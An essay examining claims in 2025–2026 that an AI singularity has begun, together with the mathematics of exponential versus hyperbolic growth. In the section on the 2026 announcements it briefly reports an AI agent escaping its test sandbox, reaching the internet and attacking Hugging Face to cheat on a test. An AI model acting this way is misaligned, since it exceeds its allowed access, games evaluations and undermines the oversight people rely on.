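Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, made this complaint at length in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He accepted for the sake of argument that the takeoff had started, and said that he would then call the present the "calm before the storm". The world starts to look strange when a superintelligence is built, not when it is merely close, so the ordinary look of life in 2025 is weak evidence about life afterwards.

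He also disputed that people had got used to AI. He thought that people, himself included, had mostly found ways to ignore it because they were busy, and had tried only a small part of what the systems could do. If he is right, some of the smoothness Altman reports comes from people reacting late, and they may have to catch up on a lot at once.

Altman wrote that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, since people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz answered that people did these things in 1000 BC, and plausibly in 100,000 BC. The present is not wildly different from the Stone Age by that standard, so Altman's point offers no reassurance about the next ten years.

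Mowshowitz mainly objects to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He wrote that they can't adapt to being killed, to losing the resources they live on, or to competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. He uses chess as an example of such competition. At first people beat computers, then computers beat people. For a while a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but eventually the person added nothing. Vinge had offered such teams as an early form of amplified intelligence, so the fact that their advantage was temporary matters to the gradual view.

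Chess is a narrow case, and human judgement is less likely to stay useful in a game with a fixed score than almost anywhere else. But gradual change can lead to a sudden event outside chess too. If a cliff loses a foot a year to the sea, the house on top still falls on a particular night. Altman's essay gives reasons to expect a smooth approach but almost none to expect a gentle result, apart from a hope that people will solve the problem of aligning AI systems with what people want.

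Mowshowitz also rejected Altman's claim that the singularity happens "bit by bit". He had no idea where that expectation came from, and thought the singularity would "give a whoosh as it flies by" and leave people nothing to manage. But he offered no separate argument that it would be sudden, and his point about the limits of adaptation would hold even if the change came slowly.

### Whether anyone could see it from inside

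Kevin Kelly holds that people living through a singularity would be unable to perceive it. His best-known argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near* is that an exponential curve looks about to shoot upward from any point along it. The argument he called most important is about levels. Neurons join up a few at a time, and at some stage there is a mind. Kelly says that from a neuron's position, this would be a slow, continuous gathering with no disruption. The mind exists on a new level, and only something on that level can perceive it.

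Kelly illustrates the point with a friend's story about people around a campfire 100,000 years ago. One of them excitedly announces that they are talking, and another asks what he means by talking. Kelly says the scene could never have happened, because singularities are visible only in retrospect. He likewise expects life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary, until people slowly realise that they have had new tools of perception for some time. When he told this to the technology investor Esther Dyson, she compared it to waking up, because a dreamer doesn't know that waking is possible.

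The campfire scene is impossible at the beginning of language, but for a simpler reason than Kelly's. To say "we are talking", a speaker needs a word for talking, and a group with such a word has already been talking for a long time. Language also probably took so many generations to develop that no one lived through more than a small part of the change. That slowness is enough to explain why nobody noticed, without any theory of levels, but the explanation doesn't apply to a change that takes ten or twenty years.

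Other changes are a better test, and people did notice some of them. Kelly gives writing as an example of a singularity that the people acquiring it could not perceive. Yet Plato was arguing about what writing would do to minds while most Greeks still couldn't read. In his *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned the inventor of writing that it would make people forgetful. In 1829, about a third of the way through the period that Brad DeLong calls the real singularity, the essayist Thomas Carlyle announced that he was living in the Mechanical Age.

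So Kelly's claim is too strong as he states it. A weaker version survives. People in the middle of a large change can see that it is large and still misjudge what is important about it. The king in Plato's story worried about memory and had nothing to say about written law or science. (Dyson's comparison has a similar weakness. About half of all people report having had at least one dream in which they knew they were dreaming.)

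Kelly also has trouble with his own evidence. He writes that a coming shift to a new level is real but will be imperceptible, which raises the question of how he knows about it if nobody living through it can perceive it. He could answer that he infers it from earlier shifts, such as language, but then other people could infer it too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version avoids this difficulty. In remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he said that someone who falls into a black hole glides over the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for good, yet to that person "everything still seems the same as before". This is correct for a large enough black hole, but the person could calculate the moment of crossing beforehand from the black hole's mass and the path of the fall. A threshold that nobody can feel can still be calculated if someone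 has specified exactly where it is.

### The announcements of 2026

By this standard, the announcements of 2026 vary a great deal, and Altman's was the vaguest. He made it on the Relentless podcast on 25 July, according to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), and added that he had been waiting for this his whole life. He also said that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence. The remarks that news reports quoted describe how the moment feels and give no reason to think the singularity has arrived.

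Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested a reason on his behalf. The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of the company's sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that mentioned this incident among other recent advances. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics.

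Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, made the fullest case for this view. On 17 October, he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok and told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. He printed the text in his newsletter, in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). In *Import AI 480*, he defined the singularity as the period when technological and scientific progress outruns "the rate at which we humans can parse out and make sense of it".

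Most of the lecture's evidence concerned science:

- Mathematicians and AI companies had used AI systems to propose solutions to long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. In many cases the core insights came from the AI.
- Researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs that AI had largely designed were in human trials.
- AI systems could operate laboratory equipment remotely.
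- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, the best score rose from 8 percent in January 2025 to 67.7 percent. On FrontierMath, a test that mathematicians wrote, it rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to 94 percent.

Clark thought the most important point was that one model could do nearly all of this. He reasoned that frontier science requires creativity, that creativity was one of the last things AI systems seemed to lack, and that a creative system should be able to do many other kinds of work, including research on AI. He also pointed out that he had taken almost 40 years to develop his own abilities, while a company with enough computers can run as many copies of a model as it likes. The world has about ten million scientists, and he asked his audience to imagine them directing a billion artificial ones.

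His last piece of evidence was a story about TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems that physicists had compiled from their own work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties out of 100. When the organisers looked into its mistakes, the model insisted that the official answers were wrong. They went back to the physicists, who in several cases found subtle errors in their own calculations, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. One of the physicists, Suvrat Raju, said he knew of no individual who could solve any significant fraction of the problems without AI.

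This is good evidence that a machine can outdo almost any single physicist across a range of problems, but also evidence that physicists can still follow the machine. Once Astra had told them where to look, they found and acknowledged their errors, which puts them in the position of Mark Twain rather than the goldfish in Vinge's comparison.

Clark's economic forecast in *Inside the Event Horizon* is milder than the title suggests. Anthropic modelled the United States economy reaching $44 trillion by 2030 under what he called "singularity-esque conditions". That would mean growth of about 8 percent a year from roughly $32 trillion in 2026. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, but China grew faster for most of the 2000s without its growth being called a singularity.

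### What would count against the claim

Most of the replies in the press were rival tests for a singularity. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve an AI that escaped people's control, set its own goals and could sustain itself. In the Hugging Face attack, the models were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

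Jackson was right that the incident proves little, but his test oddly excludes the machine I. J. Good hoped for. An ultraintelligent machine docile enough to tell people how to control it would never pass, however far it surpassed everyone. Jackson's criteria reasonably define a disaster, but a singularity might not be disastrous.

The University of Sydney article holds that the term "has a precise meaning", though Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings. By its test, machines must exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. It finds that present systems fail because they can't make themselves smarter or go on learning while they work. Bostrom partly agreed. He saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but compared working with current AI to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". That limitation is serious, but self-improvement comes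 in degrees, and a yes-or-no test for it will give no warning while people's role in improving AI gradually shrinks.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the AI industry, set a still higher standard. He wrote on his blog that a singularity is a step beyond AI that can do anything an expert can, and that the idea of having passed it is "laughable". He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten tasks that AI would have to do as well as the best people, including writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, writing legal briefs with no invented cases and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Discoveries of that kind already look more achievable for AI than they did. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the Navier–Stokes problem carries a million-dollar prize. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, likewise told Live Science that a singularity "has got to be good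 at everything and change everything". AI is still some way off that standard. Clark himself reported a test of everyday visual reasoning on which people scored 93 percent and the best model scored 54.

Seth also used Altman's picture of the curve to argue against him. If an exponential always looks steep ahead and flat behind, people would feel they were at a critical point anywhere on the curve, so the feeling isn't evidence that they are at one. Altman can't use the picture to explain why a singularity would feel ordinary and also treat the steepness ahead as a sign that it has begun.

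If someone announces a singularity without giving a test for it, the claim is hard to prove wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that if the change begins while people are still in control and life looks normal, each new thing AI does "could be treated as another sign". For example, Clark continued to collect evidence in *Import AI 482* and the previous issue of the newsletter, which had also printed his lecture. Under the heading "Symptoms of the singularity", he described Petrichor, a new company that plans to run biology experiments ordered directly by AI models. Petrichor may well be a good idea, but companies with good ideas start up every week, and it is hard to see what startup news would have counted as evidence against a singularity.

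Clark's definition is better than his example because it could in principle be measured. He mentions an AI system, built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, that proved a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day. Clark guesses that people may spend tens or hundreds of times as long understanding such papers as machines spent producing them. At a hundred times as long, people would need about ten months to understand three days of machine work.

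That ratio alone doesn't take science past the threshold. If machines produce twelve such results a year, ten mathematicians working full time can keep up. If machines produce twelve thousand, keeping up takes ten thousand mathematicians, and with fewer, the backlog of results that nobody understands grows every year. Science would cross the threshold when the backlog stopped shrinking. No one would feel the change, but someone keeping careful records of the backlog could date it.

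Clark gave no such count in the lecture, so his claim is unproven for science as a whole, though it is plausible in parts of mathematics. The count would also have to measure what people understand collectively, since no one person understands all of a Boeing 747.

Clark, Altman and Musk all lead or helped to found AI companies, and Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, accused Musk and the people at OpenAI and Anthropic of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Clark raised his own involvement, calling himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it. Their stake in AI is a reason to ask for the count without assuming its result.

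### Gradual change without a singularity

One can accept nearly everything Altman says about smooth progress and still deny that it adds up to a singularity. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in Built In's *What Is Technological Singularity?* that people may well reach superintelligence "in the old-fashioned way", through human sweat and ingenuity. Like Jeff Hawkins, Walsh seems to use the word "singularity" only for a runaway process, so he and Vinge differ mainly over what the word means.

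Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree on substance. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal even though both transformed the economy. The essay distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Methods can improve very fast, but products spread slowly because firms have to reorganise, workers have to learn, and in fields such as medicine somebody has to show that the product is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large effects to take decades.

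Electricity is the best example for people who hold this view. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly forty years factories got little benefit from electric power. Owners had replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The gains came when they learned to rebuild their factories around the production line, with power wherever a machine needed it. They would have had to learn this even with better motors.

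Part of Clark's lecture supports this view. He warned that having many proposed drugs is of little use if hospitals can test only a handful, and that the world has too few laboratories for the experiments that AI systems will want. But AI research is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because an AI company can adopt its own product as soon as it works, without persuading a regulator or rebuilding a factory. Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and the companies still have to wait for chips and power stations. Still, if Altman's research loop could run anywhere without waiting for the rest of the economy, it would be in AI research.

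Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to lose control as AI advances. They distinguish intelligence from power, and think people can limit the power they give AI systems, however intelligent those systems become. They expect that as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as industrial workers went from lifting things to running the machines that lift them.

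Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with industrialisation makes their denial of a singularity less complete than it sounds. Cosma Shalizi and DeLong think that the industrial revolution *was* the singularity. In a guide to their essay that September, Narayanan and Kapoor added that by "normal" they did not mean dull or predictable. Shalizi would readily recognise a change on the scale of industrialisation, with effects on society that nobody can foresee, as a singularity.

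They do disagree with Clark and Altman about a threshold. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates out of control within a few years. The two sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do essentially everything that people can, and that a system with that ability would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is close, but they have not argued that a series of ordinary steps could never lead to one.

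## Whether a smooth curve can contain a singularity

Kevin Kelly thinks no graph of smooth growth can show a singularity, although people who expect one to arrive step by step often point to such graphs. When he reposted *The Singularity Is Always Near*, twenty years after writing it, he added a note calling the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion" that will always seem about to happen. His argument works for exponential growth, which is the kind most people have in mind, but fails for some equally smooth curves because they reach infinity on a definite date.

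### Why an exponential has no special date

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If a quantity A starts at A0 and grows continuously at rate k, then after t years

A(t) = A0 × e^(kt)

and s years after that

A(t + s) = e^(ks) × A(t)

Starting the clock s years later on an exponential curve with growth rate k multiplies every value by e^(ks). This is equivalent to a change of units, just as switching from yards to feet multiplies every length by three without changing any shape. The curve ahead of a person in 1900 therefore has the same shape as the curve ahead of a person in 2026, so nothing in the curve singles out either year.

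Kelly illustrates this with drawings by Philip Winston. The first shows an exponential curve that looks vertical at its right-hand edge, thirty years from now. Winston then extends the curve by ten years and shrinks the picture to fit. The part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve looks vertical at the new edge instead. Anyone can repeat this indefinitely, and Kelly expects people in 3006 to be drawing charts that show the singularity as near.

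Kelly goes too far in concluding that the singularity is meaningless. An exponential can pass a level that matters for some outside reason, such as the number of scientific results that people have time to check. Water on a stove, for example, warms smoothly until it boils at 100°C, and nobody could predict the boiling point from the shape of the temperature graph up to then. Kelly's argument does show that the curve alone isn't enough to date a singularity, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who picks a date because the graph looks steep there.

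Kelly also writes, wrongly, that exponential growth is a straight line on a log-log graph, and he adds that any such graph will show a singularity at time zero. Exponential growth is straight on a semi-log graph, where time has an ordinary scale and the quantity has a logarithmic one, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. On a log-log graph both scales are logarithmic, and a straight line means a power law, in which the quantity is proportional to some power of the time since (or until) a chosen zero.

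The slip matters because Kelly's main evidence is a log-log graph, Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity". It plots how long ago each major event happened against how long it was until the next one, and the points lie close to a straight diagonal. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, it pointed to a singularity right now. Kelly reasons that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to a singularity in 1800.

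On this chart, a diagonal means that the gap between one event and the next is a fixed fraction of the time from the first event to the present. For example, events 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago have gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years between them. Gaps that follow this pattern shrink to zero at a definite date, so the acceleration is much stronger than the exponential one Kelly takes it for. But that date is the chart's zero point, which is set by when the chart is drawn.

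The choice of events probably explains why the line always leads to the present. If important things happened once a century and the list were complete, every gap would be a hundred years and the line would be level. But people list the telephone and the internet separately, and may list only one or two events from ten thousand years of the Stone Age. A list that thins out with age can produce a diagonal whatever the true pace of change was. Franklin would have listed more events from the 1700s, so his diagonal would have led to his own time.

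A real approach to a fixed date would look different. Suppose each gap between events were nine-tenths of the time then remaining until 2026. If Franklin had plotted the events up to 1800, counting back from 1800, his line would have levelled off at a gap of about 200 years instead of falling to zero, and he could have worked out that the true date was still about two centuries away. So the chart would have looked the same to Franklin only if he had chosen different events.

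### Smooth curves that reach infinity

The usual equation for growth that feeds on itself is

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed at which A grows, and r describes how strongly that speed depends on the current level of A. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

| r | Effect of doubling A on the speed of growth | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles it | A doubles every 6.9 years forever |
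| 1.5 | Multiplies it by 2.8 | A reaches infinity in 20 years |
| 2 | Multiplies it by 4 | A reaches infinity in 10 years |

When r is 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. These times add up to 10 years, however many doublings one counts. When r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before, so the total has no limit. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give the general rule. If A grows at least as fast as k × A^r and r is greater than 1, it reaches infinity no later than

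A0^(1 − r) / (k × (r − 1))

years from the start. If r is 1 or less and k stays below some limit, it never does.

A curve that reaches infinity sounds as though it must contain a jump somewhere. It doesn't. When r is 2, A follows the formula 1/(1 − 0.1t), which gives these values:

| Year | A | Growth rate at that moment | Time until A next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% a year | 5 years |
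| 5 | 2 | 20% a year | 2.5 years |
| 9 | 10 | 100% a year | 6 months |
| 9.9 | 100 | 1,000% a year | 18 days |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 10,000% a year | Under 2 days |

A grows hyperbolically. At every moment before year 10, it has a finite value and a finite growth rate. No single event between year 9 and year 9.9 starts the runaway, and each week's growth is only slightly faster than the last. Yet A rises tenfold in those eleven months, the same factor as in the first nine years. If Winston redrew the graph to end at year 9.9 or 9.99, it would look much the same, but he could not extend it to year 11, because A grows without bound as year 10 approaches.

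Year 10 is special only when time is measured by an ordinary clock. Suppose A is the speed at which a machine thinks, and the machine measures time by how much thinking it has done. When r is 2, its growth by that measure is an ordinary exponential, and year 10 never arrives because the machine does an unlimited amount of thinking before then. Kelly's claim that no date is special would then be true for the machine, though not for the people watching it.

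Toby Ord's 2026 paper explains how recent models of AI research come to have an r greater than 1. In ordinary research, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The first effect alone would keep r below 1 if the number of researchers were fixed. But suppose A is the efficiency of software that can do the research itself. Doubling A then doubles the number of artificial researchers that can run on the same computers. As Ord shows, r becomes

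r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ is how much extra researchers help (1 if they never duplicate work, less if they do), and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. A goes to infinity if λ is greater than β. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, which doesn't require any increase in intelligence. An AI could also make its successors more intelligent, so he regards the model as something like a lower bound.

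### Faster than exponential without an infinity

In the equation with A^r, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it goes to infinity. Ord shows that this neat division comes from the choice of equation. He replaces k × A^r with any function f(A). Climbing a small step then takes the size of the step divided by f(A), and adding up all the steps gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

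This total must be finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The function must also stay positive at every higher value of A, or A would stop growing.

The important exception is f(A) = k × A × log(A). The percentage growth rate is k × log(A), which rises without limit as A grows, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A remains finite at every date. If A starts at 10 and k is 0.1, A reaches 100 after 6.9 years, 10,000 after 13.9 and 100 million after 20.8. The number of zeros doubles every 6.9 years.

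Kurzweil, the man most closely associated with the technological singularity, doubted that there would be a mathematical one. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord finds the equation plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each of them benefits slightly from having more colleagues. He also admits that it applies only in a narrow range of cases, since A × log(A)² already reaches infinity in finite time, and growth could be slower if ideas get even a little harder to find.

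An accelerating growth rate therefore does not prove that a quantity will become infinite at some date. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many people would call it a runaway. If that pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would become enormous but remain finite at every date.

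This is a problem for the tests that Jafari and colleagues propose, in which AI companies would log capability, computing power and electricity use, estimate from the records how strongly improvement depends on capability, and treat an r above 1 as a warning. Whether the total time is finite depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels that systems have already reached. r could be 1.3 over the past year and 0.8 from next year on. Ord accepts such measurements as limited evidence. They would probably be more useful for warning of danger than for certifying safety, which Jafari and colleagues also want them to do.

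### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI began designing its successor at once. But a company has to design, train and deploy a model before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, and thinks earlier work neglected it. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. Those steps are too short for most people to hear, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

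If every round takes a fixed time, then only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The growth may be stupendous, but it can't reach infinity. Ord proves that an infinity at a finite date needs two things together:

- The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter stages.
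- The gains must add up to more than any fixed amount. This is the boundlessness condition.

Doing very well on one of these conditions can't make up for failing the other. Suppose every generation of one process adds a single unit, and the generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on. In a second process, the gains double with each generation (1, 2, 4, 8), but every generation takes a year.

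| Generations completed | Equal gains, halving times: total gain | Years taken | Doubling gains, fixed times: total gain | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.998 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.999998 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

The process with doubling gains grows far more per generation, but it is still finite after a million years, while the process with equal gains passes every level within two years. Ord gives more extreme examples. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. With those times, A remains finite at every point in time, even if each generation multiplies it by 2^A.

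In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described a loop in which each generation takes less time than the last. Suppose artificial researchers work to double computer speeds and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and speeds become infinite after four years. Ord treats this as an instructive toy model. Real chip factories take time to build, and each doubling of chip performance has needed more research than the last.

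A minimum generation time removes the singularity. If no generation in the process with equal gains can take less than a week, the first six still take 52, 26, 13, 6.5, 3.25 and about 1.6 weeks, but the seventh and all later ones take a week each. At the two-year mark, where A would otherwise have gone to infinity, it has gained 7 units. After that it grows linearly, by 52 units a year.

That result depends on the gains staying equal. If each generation doubles A instead, the same one-week minimum gives a quantity that doubles every week and grows by a factor of about 4.5 million billion in a year. This growth is exponential, so it never becomes infinite and no date on the curve is special. Ord warns that growth without an infinity need not be slow or safe. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

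Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum generation time. The loops that improve AI range from decades, for a successor to today's chip-making machines, through months, for better ways of training models, to seconds, for changes to the software that lets a model use tools. One objection is that no single generation time describes the whole process, because the loops overlap and a company can improve its software without waiting for new chips. But the shortest loops change only a small part of the system, and Ord expects them to run out of gains soon if the rest stays the same. An infinity would require some loop that kept getting shorter without limit and kept producing gains.

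In his sketch, progress instead starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. When generation times reach their minimum, progress settles into a second, much faster exponential, which eventually levels off as the systems approach some limit. That limit might come from the laws of physics, the kind of chip or algorithm in use, or the available training data, so it could be far below the highest intelligence possible.

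Jafari and colleagues reach a similar result by calculating the limits that a data centre's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth place on improvement. If A can grow by at most a fixed amount each day, it cannot become infinite in a finite number of days. They recommend power caps to guarantee this. Such a cap does rule out an infinity, but whether it keeps growth manageable depends on how high it is.

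### What goes to infinity

Whether an infinite A is absurd depends on what A measures. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some task, this time goes to infinity, while its success rate only rises to 100 percent. This is physically possible, and the system may still be very bad at everything else. Physicists met the same problem with black holes. In the first mathematical description of one, a term went to infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, unlike the one at the centre, came from the choice of coordinates.

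Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. An Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by the odds. People who argue about whether AI progress is "really" exponential may therefore be arguing about units. Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't affect a claim that progress will reach infinity in 2040, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too.

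Jafari and colleagues have the opposite problem. They measure capability on a logarithmic scale, by how close a system's errors on a set of tests come to the lowest level achievable. That level is a finite distance away on the scale, so capability can't go to infinity, however strong the feedback. Their definition of a singularity also includes a curve that turns vertical at a finite height, which is the only kind possible on their measure.

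### Von Foerster's curve and why it failed

The best-known attempt to fit a hyperbolic curve to history is Heinz von Foerster's 1960 formula for world population, which went to infinity on 13 November 2026:

population = 179 billion / (years remaining)^0.99

In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes the same model in the form dA/dt = k × A^r, with r about 2.

People in different centuries could have used von Foerster's curve to predict roughly the same future date for the singularity. He and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon, using the population figures up to his own time, could have predicted the date at which the curve reaches infinity to within 30 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Charlemagne to within 300. With Kurzweil's chart, the date depends on when the chart is drawn, so in Kelly's example Franklin would have found the singularity in his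 own year.

Accounts differ about when the formula failed. Anders Sandberg says that growth had departed from the formula's curve by the 1970s. Gibbs quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the formula stopped being accurate around 1993, and Willms found that the population was still larger than the formula predicted in 1994. Both dates are right, because Sandberg's refers to the growth rate and MacEachern's to the number of people.

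| Decade | Annual growth in the formula | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |

In the 1960s the population grew faster than the formula predicted. Growth then slowed when the formula predicted it would speed up, but the total stayed above the prediction until the mid-1990s. For about twenty years after the mechanism behind the formula had stopped, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula was working well.

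After that the formula and the actual population diverged quickly. Under the formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, 2026). It would have been about 205 billion at the start of 2026. The actual figure for 2026 is 8.3 billion (IPS, *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion*, 2026). The actual growth rate had peaked in 1963 at just over 2 percent a year (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026), and Our World in Data now puts it at 0.9 percent.

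The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula did leave this out, but the criticism is a little unfair to von Foerster. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to limit population growth before the planet's limits stopped it. Von Foerster studied systems that regulate themselves, and on Rocha's reading his larger point was that predictions from past data fail for such systems. Couples did largely limit births themselves, though probably few did so for the planet's sake.

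### Kremer's mechanism and Roodman's date

A good fit is more convincing when there is a reason for it. The economist Michael Kremer offered one for population growth, and the argument of Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, is short:

1. Each person has about the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs no more to make if more people use it. So the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.
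2. For most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. So population grew in step with technology.
3. The growth rate of population was therefore proportional to population itself, which means an r of 2.

If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, r is about 5/3, which still leads to an infinity. Kremer also found evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. Among societies that had no contact with one another, those that began with more people later grew faster in both technology and population.

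His world figures support the third step unevenly. Between 1500 and 1960, population rose sevenfold and its growth rate eightfold, which is close to proportional. Between 5000 BC and AD 1, population rose 34-fold while its growth rate rose by only two-thirds. Estimates for ancient times are rough, so this mismatch may not mean much, but it means that most of the support comes from the last few centuries. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* examines the broader claim that the growth rate of the world economy rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. A hyperbola will often fit a history in which growth picked up sharply near the end, even if the cause was a single change that won't happen again.

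Kremer's model also shows how the pattern could end. Population can't adjust instantly, so when technology improves fast enough, incomes rise. Above some income level, people have fewer children, and better technology stops producing population growth. The feedback between population and technology therefore weakens well before either becomes infinite.

Output might keep accelerating after population stops, since a richer world can spend more on research. David Roodman tested this possibility in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, using estimates of world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. The early figures are mostly guesses about population, multiplied by a bare subsistence income. On a semi-log graph, the data curve sharply away from any straight line, so world product hasn't grown exponentially. On a log-log graph of world product against the years remaining until 2047, the data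 lie very close to a straight line, which corresponds to an r of about 1.56.

Roodman hoped that allowing for chance would remove the infinity. He built a model in which random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, push growth up or down and affect everything afterwards. Some simulated histories took off before 3000 BC, and others still hadn't by AD 5000. But starting from the real economy of 2019, the model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The probability that output would never go to infinity was 1 in 10^69. This figure assumes that the model's form is right, so it doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong, which is much higher.

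Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and comparing the next figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, so the industrial revolution looks like a break in the trend rather than a fluctuation around it. That favours Robin Hanson's reading of the same history as a series of separate exponentials. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies world growth of more than 6 percent in 2019 and about 8.5 percent in 2026, while the world economy has recently grown at around 3 percent. The economy is now falling behind the curve, much as population fell behind von Foerster's, though the curve could still be right about the long run if AI raises growth soon.

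Roodman also showed that more than one equation can produce the infinity. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough of that output to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, investment is four times as large, the inputs triple, and output rises ninefold to 36. After another generation, output is 1,764. Robert Solow's standard model of growth doesn't have this acceleration because he assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people spend on research.

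Each of Roodman's generations takes a fixed time, so his example reaches infinity only when he replaces the generations with infinitely many infinitely small steps. He recognised this, writing that "time lags forestall infinities" six years before Ord worked out exactly how short the lags would have to become.

### What the date means if nothing can reach it

Hardly anyone expects a real infinity, so the date that a hyperbolic model gives is best read as the date by which the model must fail. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who go further and say that such infinities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", which they describe as abrupt.

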